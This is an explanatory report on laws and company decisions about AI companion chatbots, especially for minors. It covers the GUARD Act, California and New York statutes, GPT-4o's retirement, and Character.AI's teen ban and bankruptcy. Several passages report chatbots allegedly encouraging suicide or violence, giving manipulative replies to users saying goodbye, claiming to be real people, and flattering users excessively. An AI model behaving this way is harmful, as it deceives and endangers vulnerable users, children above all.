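ITIF adds that most young people use companions as tools and do not mistake them for friends. Common Sense Media's survey broadly supports this: nearly two-thirds of the teenagers who had tried a companion used or saw it as a tool. But the bill's supporters are worried about the minority who treat it as a friend.

Hawley replies that the bill bans children only from companions, not from all chatbots. That works if companions are easy to separate from other chatbots. ITIF reads the definition as covering chatbots that show empathy, ask personal questions and offer emotional support, and ChatGPT does all of these. A company that feared prosecution might shut teenagers out of a general-purpose assistant entirely, or make it so impersonal that it failed to respond to a child in distress. Hawley's reply would be much stronger if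 the courts confined the ban to products built around a simulated relationship.

ITIF would rather improve parental controls. A.F. told the senators that she had used parental controls, set screen limits and kept her son off social media, and still took months to find the conversations. Although one family's experience doesn't show that better controls would fail, it does show that parents need to know what the app is doing if policy is to rely on them. Garcia's demand for access to children's data was meant to give parents that knowledge.

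In August, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) set out ITIF's wider view that policymakers should avoid "moral panic" and address "documented harms" with targeted safeguards. Supporters of the GUARD Act could accept that test for its criminal provisions, because sexual messages to children are a documented harm, but the Act's ban on companions for everyone under 18 goes well beyond what that test would allow.

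The full Senate had not voted on the bill by early December 2026. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The rival bills in Congress

The GUARD Act now competes with the KIDS Act, a package of online-safety measures that the House of Representatives passed by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, explains that the House had removed the duty of care that senators consider essential. This duty would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors, and let others hold them to account if they did not. The dispute is mainly about social media (Roll Call, *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide*, 2026), but it now involves chatbot rules too.

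The Senate Commerce Committee approved its own package unanimously on 5 August. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that it includes a duty to "exercise reasonable care" on social media. AI companies would have to protect children's privacy and offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's chatbot use. This is closer to what ITIF wants than the GUARD Act is, because parents decide and the child keeps access.

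Two other Senate bills have sponsors from both parties. John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June in response to worries about children relying on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a July bill that would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots from encouraging self-harm or behaving romantically with children. Children could still use companion chatbots under this bill, but not under the GUARD Act.

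Civil-liberties groups dislike much of this legislation, including the versions that leave decisions to families. EFF's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) opposes another Senate proposal for the reason given in the article's title. Mullin also argues, in an article on Techdirt, that the KIDS Act would lead companies to check everyone's age. Under the bill's own terms, one part should not be read as requiring age verification. But the bill applies different standards to different services, and Mullin expects cautious companies to adopt the strictest checks everywhere. This prediction is believable, because a company risks a penalty for admitting a child but risks little by turning away an adult.

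In September, Senate negotiators were also drafting a much broader AI bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, says it would override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, passing the bill could therefore undo some of the state rules on companion chatbots. In the United States, only state legislatures have put such rules into force so far.

### California and New York

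California's SB 243, which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It took effect in January 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Companies must disclose that the chatbot is not human, follow a protocol when a user is in crisis, block sexual content for minors and remind them to take breaks. People harmed by a violation can sue. From July 2027, companies must also report to the state each year on their crisis referrals. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives that date as the effective date of the law itself.

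On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, sexual conduct or other specified harms. Newsom warned in his veto message that such broad restrictions might lead to a total ban on chatbots for minors. ITIF raised a similar objection to the GUARD Act. The bill's sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promised to try AB 1064 again (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, *Governor Newsom Signs Social Media Warning Label and Nudification Legislation*, 2025).

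Less than a year later California had a stronger law. In August, Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed two bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, that would require companion chatbot companies to verify ages, assess the risks to children every year and submit to independent audits. On 10 September Newsom signed legislation that included risk assessments and audits. The new laws also limit the length of chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Auditing suits this dispute because the companies hold most of the evidence, and people outside them will now be able to examine it.

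New York's S 9051 bans 12 categories of "unsafe" chatbot features for anyone under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, during her re-election campaign, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that a chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person with emotions or that it has an actual relationship with the child. It also may not use flattery or encourage secrecy. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

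James Steyer of Common Sense Media called the law the strongest of its kind in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, thought several of its categories were too vague to show where ordinary conversation ends. If a chatbot tells a boy that the opening of his essay is superb, for example, the company might have to defend that as an honest opinion.

The definition is also broad. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes it as covering any generative system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, with exemptions for customer service, research or technical assistance, and a business's internal use. A customer-service bot loses its exemption if it can chat about other subjects. The law therefore appears to cover ChatGPT as well as Replika, so it would still apply if children moved from a companion app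 to an assistant.

These are the main American measures as they stood in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Through committee in April; no Senate vote | Bans companions for minors |
| House KIDS Act | Passed the House in June; Senate wants a duty of care | Online safety for minors |
| Senate Commerce package | Through committee in August | Family accounts for chatbots |
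| SAFE KIDS Act and Kim–Husted bill | Introduced in June and July | Safeguards for minors |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure and crisis protocols, with extra duties for minors |
| California AB 1064 | Vetoed in October 2025 | Would have restricted companions for minors |
| California's 2026 chatbot law | Signed in September | Risk assessments and audits for child safety |
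| New York S 9051 | Signed in October; in force from January 2027 | Bans 12 kinds of feature for minors |

### What evidence the lawmakers used

Supporters of the laws persuaded people mainly with stories about individual children. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul read out a letter from a Californian mother whose sixteen-year-old son had confided in a chatbot before his suicide. She said that the chatbot had been "actively encouraging him". Such a letter is a good reason to investigate a product and, if the logs confirm it, to change the product, but it doesn't show whether companions harm most of the teenagers who use them.

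Statistics played a smaller part, and lawmakers sometimes handled them badly. When Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, he said that more than 70 per cent of American children were using these products. He was evidently citing Common Sense Media's figure of 72 per cent, which includes teenagers who had tried a companion only once. In California, SB 243 relied on two studies that had not yet been peer reviewed, as Freethink complained.

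The best research would not have given legislators a much firmer basis for a ban. Trials that included a comparison group without a chatbot found effects ranging from a small benefit to a small harm, and all of them studied adults or university students. Nobody has tested whether taking companions away from minors makes them better or worse off. Voting for a ban as a precaution is defensible, on the reasoning that children are more easily hurt and companies have not shown the products to be safe, but research has not shown that companions harm children.

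Rules against particular designs have better evidence behind them. Notably, De Freitas and colleagues conducted an audit and experiments on chatbots' manipulative replies to users saying goodbye, though they did not measure lasting harm. LaCasse reports that California's new law bars emotionally manipulative behaviour, and a regulator could test for it much as those researchers did.

The case for crisis protocols is also good, because so many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide that even a rare fault in its replies affects many of them. Lawmakers know less about which replies help. Techdirt's writers fear that companies will end the conversation to protect themselves, and companies could do so and still comply with a law that only requires them to have a protocol. SB 243's annual reports could help if they led someone to find out what happened to users afterwards.

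Disclosure rules are the easiest to pass but probably do the least to reduce attachment, because most of the users researchers have interviewed already know they are talking to software. A rule against chatbots claiming to be human is still worthwhile, since Garcia's suit alleged that characters claimed to be real people.

The reminders also come late. New York and Washington require them every three hours during long conversations, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). A user who spent Garcia's average of two hours a day in one sitting would not see a second notice. The GUARD Act as introduced would have repeated the disclosure every 30 minutes. The same user would then see it several times a night and might soon learn to ignore it.

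### Laws about children and arguments from adults

Student Privacy Compass (2026) tracks the chatbot bills advancing through state legislatures and Congress, grouping them under headings that include age checks, bans on access for minors, parental consent and content prohibited for minors. The organised user defence comes mostly from adults. A person could consistently defend the choice of Vera, the 44-year-old who has a romance with a version of Claude, and want a fourteen-year-old boy kept off Character.AI, because their situations are so different.

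Both sides often overlook the difference between adults and children. Campaigners cite the deaths of teenagers when they describe what companion chatbots do to "people", and users reply that they are adults who know their own minds. The argument that adults may choose their own company doesn't justify letting a child have a companion, and a law for minors doesn't show whether Vera is deluded.

A law for minors still affects adults, because companies have to find out which users are minors. New York's ban covers minors and anyone whose age the company has not checked. Suppose Marta, the nurse, moves to New York. From January, her companion Theo will not be allowed to tell her he has feelings for her until the app has established that she is an adult. Most people will find this a nuisance, but someone who hides a companion from her family will have to let a company confirm who is behind the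 account and risk that information leaking.

New York has tried to limit that risk. LaCasse notes that companies must offer at least one method that does not require a government identity document, and must delete the age data after the check. Users will have to trust companies to delete it. If many adults refuse the check, they will lose features that the law's sponsors never meant to take from them.

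Some rules deliberately cover adults. SB 243's disclosure and crisis duties protect users of any age, and the GUARD Act would require its notices for everyone. Oregon and Washington have also passed companion chatbot laws, which take effect in January 2027 according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Adults can also go to court. Axios reports that a father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that Gemini had encouraged his son to plan a mass attack and then to kill himself. Levy reports that eight states have also sued OpenAI, in part for deceiving adults.

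China has proposed going much further. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would require a guardian's consent before a minor used such a service for emotional companionship, but many of its other requirements would apply to users of all ages. A company would have to watch for signs of dependence, interrupt anyone who had been talking for two hours, and have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide. It could not design a service with the goal of replacing social contact.

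American civil-liberties groups would find much of that alarming, since a company can only detect dependence by monitoring what people confide, and Chinese companies have little power to refuse the state's requests for data. Yet two of the draft's duties match what adult users and their critics have separately asked for. A companion could not obstruct a user who wanted to leave, and a company would have to handle the withdrawal of a feature properly, for example by giving advance notice.

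## What developers changed

A company can change a chatbot overnight, much faster than a legislature can act. Developers intended several of the biggest changes to make their products safer, but some distressed the users they were meant to protect.

### Replika removes erotic role-play

Luka, the company behind Replika, sold romance with its chatbots as part of a paid subscription. On 2 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It feared for children and emotionally fragile adults, and objected that Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender but did not check their age. Luka faced a possible fine of 20 million euros.

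Within days, companions worldwide began refusing erotic role-play. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, cited safety, but the company published no data on whether the role-play had harmed adults. The Italian order cannot fully explain the change, which also applied to paying adults in other countries. Age checks would have addressed the authority's objection more directly, though a filter was quicker to install.

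Some users took the refusals as rejection by a partner, and the volunteers who ran a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March Kuyda let anyone who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version. She wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to give users "their partners back exactly the way they were". People who joined later still had the filter.

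### Grief after a personality change

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study by De Freitas and his colleagues that measured the reaction to this update and to OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025. They collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, and compared the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after. Because each update was sudden, a sudden shift in the posts is probably a reaction to it.

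| Share of posts (per cent) | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, before the update | 13 | 20 |
| Negative, after the update | 38 | 33 |
| Mentioning mental health, among posts about losing an attachment | 20 | 15 |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The last row covers only posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, and the researchers were counting words such as "depressed", not diagnosing anyone, so it does not mean that a fifth of Replika users became depressed or suicidal. Unhappy users also have more reason to post after an update, which would raise the negative share even if most people's mood had not changed. De Freitas expects Reddit users to react more strongly than average, but he suspects the design of the apps contributes too.

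The negative share rose by 25 percentage points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT. OpenAI's advance advertising of GPT-5 is a poor explanation for the smaller rise, even though Luka's change was abrupt, because announcing a new model does not tell users that the old one will be removed. Many Replika users had also lost a romantic partner, whereas many ChatGPT users had lost a tool. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users within days, so it had partly undone the loss for most of the 30 days after the update. Luka's reversal came too late to affect the study's results.

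The findings support the claim that a safety change can itself cause harm. They cannot show whether the harm outweighed the harm prevented, because nobody knows how users would have fared if the companies had not changed the chatbots.

### OpenAI withdraws, restores and retires GPT-4o

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, after 451 days by Wu's count. OpenAI wanted a single system that would choose a suitable model for each question, so that users would not have to pick from a long menu. It also listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's safety improvements over GPT-4o. The company had already studied emotional reliance with the MIT Media Lab, so it had reason to expect that GPT-4o's removal would upset some people.

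Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users only and made GPT-5 warmer.

OpenAI then came under pressure from the opposite direction when Adam Raine's parents sued it on 26 August over their son's death. A week later the company announced that it would pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, "regardless of which model a person first selected". It said that these models followed its safety rules more consistently. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a conversation. Someone paying to keep GPT-4o might therefore get replies from a different model when she was most upset. This is a reasonable precaution for a suicidal user, but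 someone who is only sad could feel abandoned again.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also understates demand, because free users could not choose GPT-4o. It shows that keeping the model would have served a small group, but it does not measure how much losing it would hurt them.

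After the withdrawal, software developers could still pay to use an older version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI removed the continually updated one on 17 February. Wu notes that the newest fixed copy dates from November 2024, so a user who rebuilt her companion with another company's software would be talking to an earlier version than the one she had lost.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

In its October 2025 announcement of figures on psychosis and suicide, OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, about 1.2 million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The signs appeared in 0.03 per cent of messages.

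OpenAI was looking for exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's other relationships, obligations or wellbeing, so the figure is closer to an estimate of harmful dependence than to a count of people who feel a bond. Emotional use of chatbots is wider than that. A poll that Boles cites found that 27 per cent of Americans use them for personal matters, including relationship advice, romantic chats and social connection.

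OpenAI also published results for an updated GPT-5. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance, 97 per cent of the new model's replies passed OpenAI's automated test, up from 50 per cent for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers about emotional reliance. This is more evidence than most companies have offered, but OpenAI wrote the standard and chose the test conversations. The clinicians agreed only about three-quarters of the time when they rated replies across the sensitive topics. Replies that meet the standard may also leave users as dependent as before.

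On the same day, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The models may offer company, but they should support a user's ties to other people and avoid language that encourages isolation or reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI said it would also test new models for emotional reliance before releasing them. At the time it was facing the Raine lawsuit and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into companion chatbots.

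Anthropic was under less pressure because the Commission's order did not include it and it requires users to be adults. In June 2025 it published a study of about 4.5 million conversations with Claude, using software that groups conversations by topic without showing them to researchers. About 2.9 per cent were emotional or personal, a category that included coaching and counselling. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent of all conversations. People's language tended to become slightly more positive during the emotional or personal conversations, and Claude resisted requests in fewer than one in ten supportive conversations, mostly for safety reasons.

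The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not track people who came back every night, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could not measure dependence. The 0.5 per cent figure is also a share of conversations, not of users. In January 2026 the company and its academic co-authors published a study that looked for more worrying patterns in 1.5 million conversations. They found strong attachment to Claude in about one conversation in 1,200, and strong reliance or dependency in about one in 2,500.

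That month Anthropic published a constitution for Claude describing the character and conduct it wants the model to have. Under this guidance, Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, but should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone getting through a divorce might endorse relying on Claude, but someone who has stopped answering friends' calls might not. This test respects adults' choices but is hard to apply, because a chatbot has only what the user tells it, and a lonely user may sincerely endorse a habit that is making her lonelier.

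### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for teenagers

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company also introduced a system for estimating and checking users' ages. Until the ban took effect, teenagers would have a daily limit, starting at two hours and shrinking over the following weeks.

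The company cited the "evolving landscape around AI and teens" and did not mention the lawsuits in its post. Futurism's *Scratch That* quotes the company's explanation that it had faced questions, from regulators and in news reports, about how open-ended chat affects teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The company thus conceded that filtering out sexual or violent messages might not be enough, although questions from regulators are not evidence of harm.

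Character.AI prepared for the teenagers' reaction more carefully than Luka had. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* reports that the company consulted teenagers through ConnectSafely, a non-profit organisation, about how to break the news without talking down to anyone. It gave users time to download their chats and wrote to them, "We are deeply sorry." It also worked with two mental health services, Koko and ThroughLine, to direct people in distress to human help.

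Many teenagers were upset anyway. In *More than a Chatbot* (Bryant, 2025), a member of ConnectSafely's youth council explains that the council had predicted grief, confusion and anger. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes a thirteen-year-old who was losing her memories with the characters and a Reddit user who wrote, "I cried over it for days". Another user had turned to the app for comfort when friends and a therapist were unavailable. These reactions show that some teenagers were strongly attached, but not whether they were better or worse off a few months later.

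The cutoff created a chance to test the app's effects. Users a few months short of their eighteenth birthday lost the characters, while otherwise similar users a few months past it kept them. If researchers had followed both groups, a difference in sleep or loneliness would have been good evidence of the app's effect on older teenagers, though weaker evidence of its effect on thirteen-year-olds.

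Kentucky sued Character.AI in January, after the company had closed the chats. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky was the first state to bring a case over harm from a chatbot.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets an American business keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said the service would close if nobody made a suitable offer. It also told users how to export their data or delete their accounts, and linked to resources for those who needed support.

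The chief executive, Colin Adams, described the finances in a court declaration. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives these figures from 404 Media's report on it, and the averages for 2026 follow from the totals for January to August:

| Item | Million US dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, 2026 (average) | 7.0 |
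| Salaries and benefits, 2026 (average) | 2.5 |
| Revenue from all sources, best month ever | 5.3 |
| Loss, August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

In its best month, Character.AI earned less revenue than it spent on computing in an average month of 2026, before paying any staff or lawyers. Lawsuits therefore cannot fully explain its bankruptcy. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, writes that by the company's account, legal costs contributed, but the business was unsustainable even without them.

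爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* ("When an AI companion company dies", 2026) reports that the company had about 12 million monthly users. Based on that figure, it was losing roughly 70 US cents per user each month. The article also says the company owed Google 4 million dollars and law firms about 2.6 million. These are unpaid bills, so they do not show the lawsuits' total cost.

The legal pressure may have done further damage that the table does not show. Removing teenagers from open-ended chat probably reduced the company's user numbers and advertising revenue, and a business facing lawsuits is harder to sell or finance. But employees were also leaving because they doubted the company would survive, and larger rivals could raise money or subsidise their chatbots from other businesses, so nobody can separate these causes precisely.

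The accounts also complicate the argument that companion companies profit from keeping people talking. Every reply costs money to generate, so a free user who talks for three hours a night can cost the company more than one who leaves after ten minutes, unless advertising or purchases cover the difference. Character.AI introduced advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. To save money, it also replaced its own models with ones anyone can download and adapt. Switching to a cheaper model can change a character, just as a safety update can, and the company may not tell users why.

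### What happens to the chats

Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. The standard contract that the company filed for bidders on 5 November included none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The judge could still have added protections when approving a sale.

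By late November, 42 attorneys general were objecting to Character.AI's sale of users' chat histories. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The company had not erased what teenagers wrote before it ended their chats. The attorneys general said that the data included risk scores for users whom the company had flagged, and that the company had promised in its privacy policy not to sell personal information. Just before the auction, Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) described a $10 million deal that put no privacy limits on the buyer, a company formed a day before it bid.

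The auction result, announced on 2 December, was better for children's privacy because the new owner will not receive under-18s' accounts or data. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models, at more than 32 million dollars. Disney is to pay 20 million dollars for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology. In early December, the court had yet to approve the sale, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

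Adults' chats will transfer, so that they can carry on with the same characters. Deleting every conversation would protect users' privacy from a new owner they did not choose, but would also destroy what many of them most want to keep. Asking each adult whether to transfer or delete their history would respect both wishes, though people who no longer open the app might never see the question. Children who gave a false age may still have their chats transferred, because the exclusion covers only users the company has identified as under 18.

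### Notice, gradual change and old models

Giving users notice before removing a feature is the easiest way to soften the loss. It lets them say goodbye, save their conversations and arrange other support. The teenagers on Character.AI had four weeks' notice and some still grieved, but nobody can tell how much the notice helped because there was no similar group without it to compare them with. The main drawback of giving notice is that a dangerous feature stays in use for longer.

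A gradual change gives people time to build other habits. Character.AI lowered teenagers' daily limit before the cutoff, but allowed less than four weeks in total. A slower reduction would suit someone who talks to a companion every evening, but the company would have to keep running a service it considers unsafe. Gradually changing a companion's personality is riskier than gradually reducing the time allowed. If Marta's Theo became a little colder each week, she would have no clear moment to say goodbye and might think she had done something wrong.

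Companies can also preserve the record of a relationship. The Chinese chatbot Doubao ended conversations with custom characters in July 2026 but kept users' data until 15 October. 爱范儿 points out that a chat log shows what a character has said but not how it would answer next. Marta could reread every conversation with Theo but could not tell him about her day. Other people can also get hold of exported chats, which matters to someone who has hidden the relationship.

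Keeping an old model available spares users the loss for as long as the company can afford it. Anthropic said in November 2025 that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number of models. It promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists, and it kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying users. Preserving a model's weights doesn't give users access to it, but it makes it possible to bring the model back.

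Keeping an old model available also preserves its faults. OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and in Keeman and Keeman's test GPT-4o was worse than its successors at detecting danger. Restricting an old model to its existing users, as Luka did with Replika, limits how many people are exposed to its faults. But those users are the most attached to the model, and may be the least willing to stop using it if it starts to harm them.

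OpenAI tried an easier substitute when it made GPT-5 warmer and later let users adjust its tone. This may satisfy people who missed a friendly manner, but not those who missed a particular companion. Warmth may also make the next replacement hurt more, since Kirk's trial found that people became more attached to friendlier versions of a chatbot.

Companies often release updates to some users before others, so they could test which of these methods works. They could randomly give one group two weeks' notice of a routine model retirement and another group three months, then survey both groups before and after the retirement about how they are sleeping and coping. They would need users' consent and would need independent researchers to publish the results. They should not delay an urgent safety fix for the experiment.
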